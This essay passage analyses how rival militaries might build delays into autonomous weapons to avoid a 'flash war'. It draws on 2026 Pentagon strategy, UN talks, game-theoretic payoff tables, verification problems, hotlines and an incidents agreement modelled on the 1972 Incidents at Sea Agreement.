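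The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, is mostly about how quickly the armed forces obtain software and learn to use it. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes an instruction to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". That is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants weapons to fire without waiting. But the strategy also creates a board that can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement is written into law. If a compulsory delay existed only as departmental policy, officials might waive the requirement to build and test it, whereas only Congress could remove a delay written into law.

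The international statements are no more specific. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not specify how long that decision should take. A president could order a launch one minute after a false warning and still comply. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a list of voluntary commitments. States that endorse it should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not set a minimum time for anyone to do so. Neither China nor Russia was among the first states to endorse it.

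### The UN talks

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The experts had agreed on possible elements of such an instrument before the conference, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026).

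About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the idea (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters). The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. A Greek-language InfoCom report adds that Russia's objections to the procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, and that some observers and former officers want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this in the 1990s and produced a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries might still influence what other armies buy, but it would not slow the forces most likely to fight a flash war between great powers.

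A binding instrument might also not require a delay. The International Committee of the Red Cross, one of the main supporters of new rules, has recommended limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate and over what area. These limits wouldn't guarantee a person any minimum time to make a decision. They could make two sides' weapons less likely to meet, but weapons that did meet could react just as fast.

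### What each side wants

Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to build a delay into their weapons. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, on an invented scale. The other country's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival delays | Rival stays fast |
|---|---|---|
| Country delays | 10: false alarms have time to come to light | 0: the country may lose forces before it can respond |
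| Country stays fast | 12 or 8: a military advantage, but still some risk of accidental war | 4: a flash war is possible and neither side has the advantage |

Whether an agreement can last depends on the bottom-left number, which is a country's payoff for staying fast while its rival delays. If it is 12, staying fast is better whatever the rival does, because the country gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival delays and 4 instead of 0 if the rival stays fast. Both countries therefore stay fast and get 4 each, although they could have had 10 each by delaying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to delay would collapse, because each side would gain by breaking it.

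If the number is 8, each country prefers to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game. Mutual delay can last, since neither side gains by abandoning it alone, but so can mutual speed, since neither wants to be the only one waiting. Let q be the chance that the rival really has built in the delay. Delaying is then worth 10q, and staying fast is worth

8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 4q

Delaying is better when q is more than two thirds. If the country protects its forces so that waiting alone is worth 3 instead of 0, the required confidence falls to one third. Hardened bases and hidden launchers can therefore make up for some gaps in inspection.

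Even in the prisoner's dilemma, rivals who expect many crises might keep to a delay. A side that cheats gains 2 once, but it could lose 6 in every later crisis if the other side gives up the delay in response. This deters cheating only if the other side would notice it. The deterrent is also weak when the delay matters most, because a government that expects the present crisis to end in war has little reason to care about the next one.

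### Evidence about which case holds

American statements support both versions. When Robert Work said in 2016 that the United States might have to delegate more to machines if a competitor did, he was describing an assurance game. The Pentagon gave a similar reason in targeting doctrine that it revised in April 2026 but did not publish. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the document gives adversaries' progress in AI as one reason American forces may need "completely autonomous systems". The other is the speed of future warfare, which a promise from one rival might not change. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

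Admiral Cooper said his aim in the Iran war was to make decisions faster than the enemy could react. This fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because it treats being faster than the other side as the goal. But he was talking about a much weaker opponent, with no prospect of a mutual delay. All such statements are also imperfect evidence, because a government that wanted fast weapons for its own advantage would probably still say its rivals had forced it to build them.

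Spending and organisation are harder to fake than words, but they don't show a country's motive either. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A country would make this investment if it wanted an advantage, but also if it only feared falling behind. Xi called at the White House in September for keeping AI "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*), but this committed him to nothing that an outsider could check.

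Whether rivals could agree on a delay probably depends on the weapon. Mutual restraint is plausible for nuclear missiles if both sides have secure submarines, and Biden and Xi have agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. An agreement could exempt guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Agreement would be hardest for attacks on ships, launchers and airfields, because the side that doesn't wait could gain a real advantage. If negotiators sought a single delay for every weapon, disagreement over these attacks could prevent a deal on the others.

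Negotiators would also have to define which weapons the delay covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Negotiators could avoid this problem by attaching the delay to an act, such as any attack on a crewed ship, so that the rule applied no matter how much of the work a machine had done.

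### A delay that nobody can see

Two governments that both preferred mutual delay would still want to check that the other had kept its word. The proposed five-second floor and the trigger of a battlefield circuit breaker could each be a few lines of software. Inspectors might find the delay in the code, and the army could load a version without it the next day. An army could also break the agreement by accident. Knight Capital did not know that one of its eight servers was still running old software, and an army might have to keep track of thousands of drones.

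A rival could instead time the weapons' responses from outside. A ship that returned fire after one second would show that it had no five-second delay. But warships seldom fire at each other in peacetime, so the rival would learn this only once a war had begun. A slow response in an exercise would prove little, because the crew could have switched the delay on just for the exercise.

Secrecy makes a delay even harder to verify. To check it properly, inspectors would need to know its exact length and its exemptions. An enemy with that information would know how many seconds it had before the other side could fire, and which attacks would allow an immediate response. Both sides might therefore agree to a delay in principle but refuse the inspections that would make it credible.

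Burak Oktenli wants the hold he proposes before irreversible strikes to be built into separate hardware, which would be easier to inspect. If the hardware were a timer between the weapon's computer and its launcher, inspectors could test it without seeing how the software recognises targets. They would still have to check that no other circuit could fire the weapon. These inspections are feasible for a few dozen large missile launchers, but hardly for thousands of cheap drones that a factory can modify in an afternoon.

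### Distance, locks and alert levels

Keeping two forces apart creates a delay that no software update can remove, because anything one side launches takes time to arrive. Both sides can measure the distance with radar and satellites.

| Threat | Speed | Distance that gives one minute | Distance that gives ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 40 metres a second | 2.4 km | 24 km |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 250 metres a second | 15 km | 150 km |
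| Missile at Mach 5 | 1,700 metres a second | 102 km | 1,020 km |

These times are upper limits, because a defender also needs time to detect the launch and act. Keeping armed drones 24 kilometres from a rival's ships is practical in open sea, but geography often rules out the method against fast missiles. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, which a Mach 5 missile would cover in 76 seconds. Distance also provides no delay in cyberspace, and small drones can be hard to see on radar.

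Physical separation inside one country's forces can work in a similar way. A crew that stores missiles away from their launchers needs minutes or hours to put them back, and a satellite may see the work. An inspector can check the arrangement by visiting, without access to secret code. The drawback is that separation could start the race to rearm that opponents of de-alerting fear. A lock inside a weapon is less useful between rivals. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons protect against unauthorised use, but a foreign government cannot see whether someone has already entered the code.

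Governments also watch each other's alert levels by counting the bombers on a runway or the submarines in port. This helps with large forces that take time to prepare. The change that matters most for a flash war is harder to see, because an officer can switch a ship's gun from manual to automatic without changing how the ship looks from outside. Rivals can therefore monitor the size of nearby forces far more easily than whether a person or a machine will decide to use them.

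### Acting first and hoping for a response

A government can build in a delay without waiting for a treaty. Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the rival, because a delay can keep a country from starting an unwanted war over a false alarm. In the assurance game, a visible unilateral step can also make the rival confident enough to follow.

At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union took similar steps to restrain their nuclear forces, without a treaty or inspections to enforce them. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises about short-range weapons, and without inspections they had no agreed way to find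 out. The two governments were also on unusually good terms, which the United States and China are not. Bush's decision on bombers would be a better model for military AI than the promises about short-range weapons, because satellites could show whether the aircraft were still on alert.

### Calling the other side

A hotline needs no inspection either. It helps rivals show restraint sooner, though it doesn't slow down an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the following year.

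The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel in a flash war, because the channel seems to have a different purpose.

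Specialists interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with AI agents that break into computer systems or cause serious damage by accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on how bad an incident must be before one side tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

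US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to share practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not make clear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That day they and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

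A working hotline would be too slow for the opening shots. In the hypothetical encounter between six drones and a warship, 20 seconds pass between the first swerve and the launch of missiles at a base on land. A call would take minutes, so it could help only with what the two governments did next. The caller would also have to know that its own system had made a mistake, and Knight Capital's staff took most of an hour to work that out about theirs. The other side would have to answer. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The other side would also have to believe the message, although an attacker might well call its first strike an accident to gain time.

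### An incidents agreement for machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the 1960s the two navies had followed and harassed each other so closely that ships collided. The 1972 agreement regulated how crews behaved when they met, without limiting either navy's size or weapons. Several of its rules would adapt fairly easily to autonomous systems.

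| Rule of 1972 | Possible rule for autonomous systems |
|---|---|
| Stay well clear of the other side's ships to avoid collisions | Keep armed drones a fixed distance from crewed ships |
| Do not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships | Program drones not to make attack runs at the other side's ships |
| Warn in advance of activities that endanger ships or aircraft | Announce swarm exercises some days ahead |
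| Exchange information about incidents and meet every year | Compare recorded tracks after an incident and change the software if necessary |

Distance rules are much easier to verify than a delay in software, because each side can see on every patrol whether the other's drones keep their distance. A five-second delay can't be observed until somebody fires. Months of compliance would raise each side's confidence in the other, which the assurance game requires. As long as its sensors work, software may also follow a distance rule more reliably than a captain, who might break it to impress his superiors.

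The 1972 agreement suited two navies that both saw collisions as accidents to avoid. Such rules are weaker when one side creates the danger on purpose. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. China objects to American patrols near its coast and may accept some risk to discourage them. Uncrewed aircraft could make this worse, since leaders may take greater risks with them.

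An incidents agreement could also limit the response to a violation. The two sides might agree that either may shoot down a drone that comes too close, but may not attack the ship or base that sent it, and that the drone's owner will not retaliate for the loss. The exchange between the drones and the warship would then have ended with one destroyed drone, because the other five would not have been allowed to fire. This brings the feedback loop's gain below 1, which a delay alone cannot do. The five drones would still need software that obeyed the rule, and the ship's crew could not check that beforehand, but they would not have to hold their fire while they found out.
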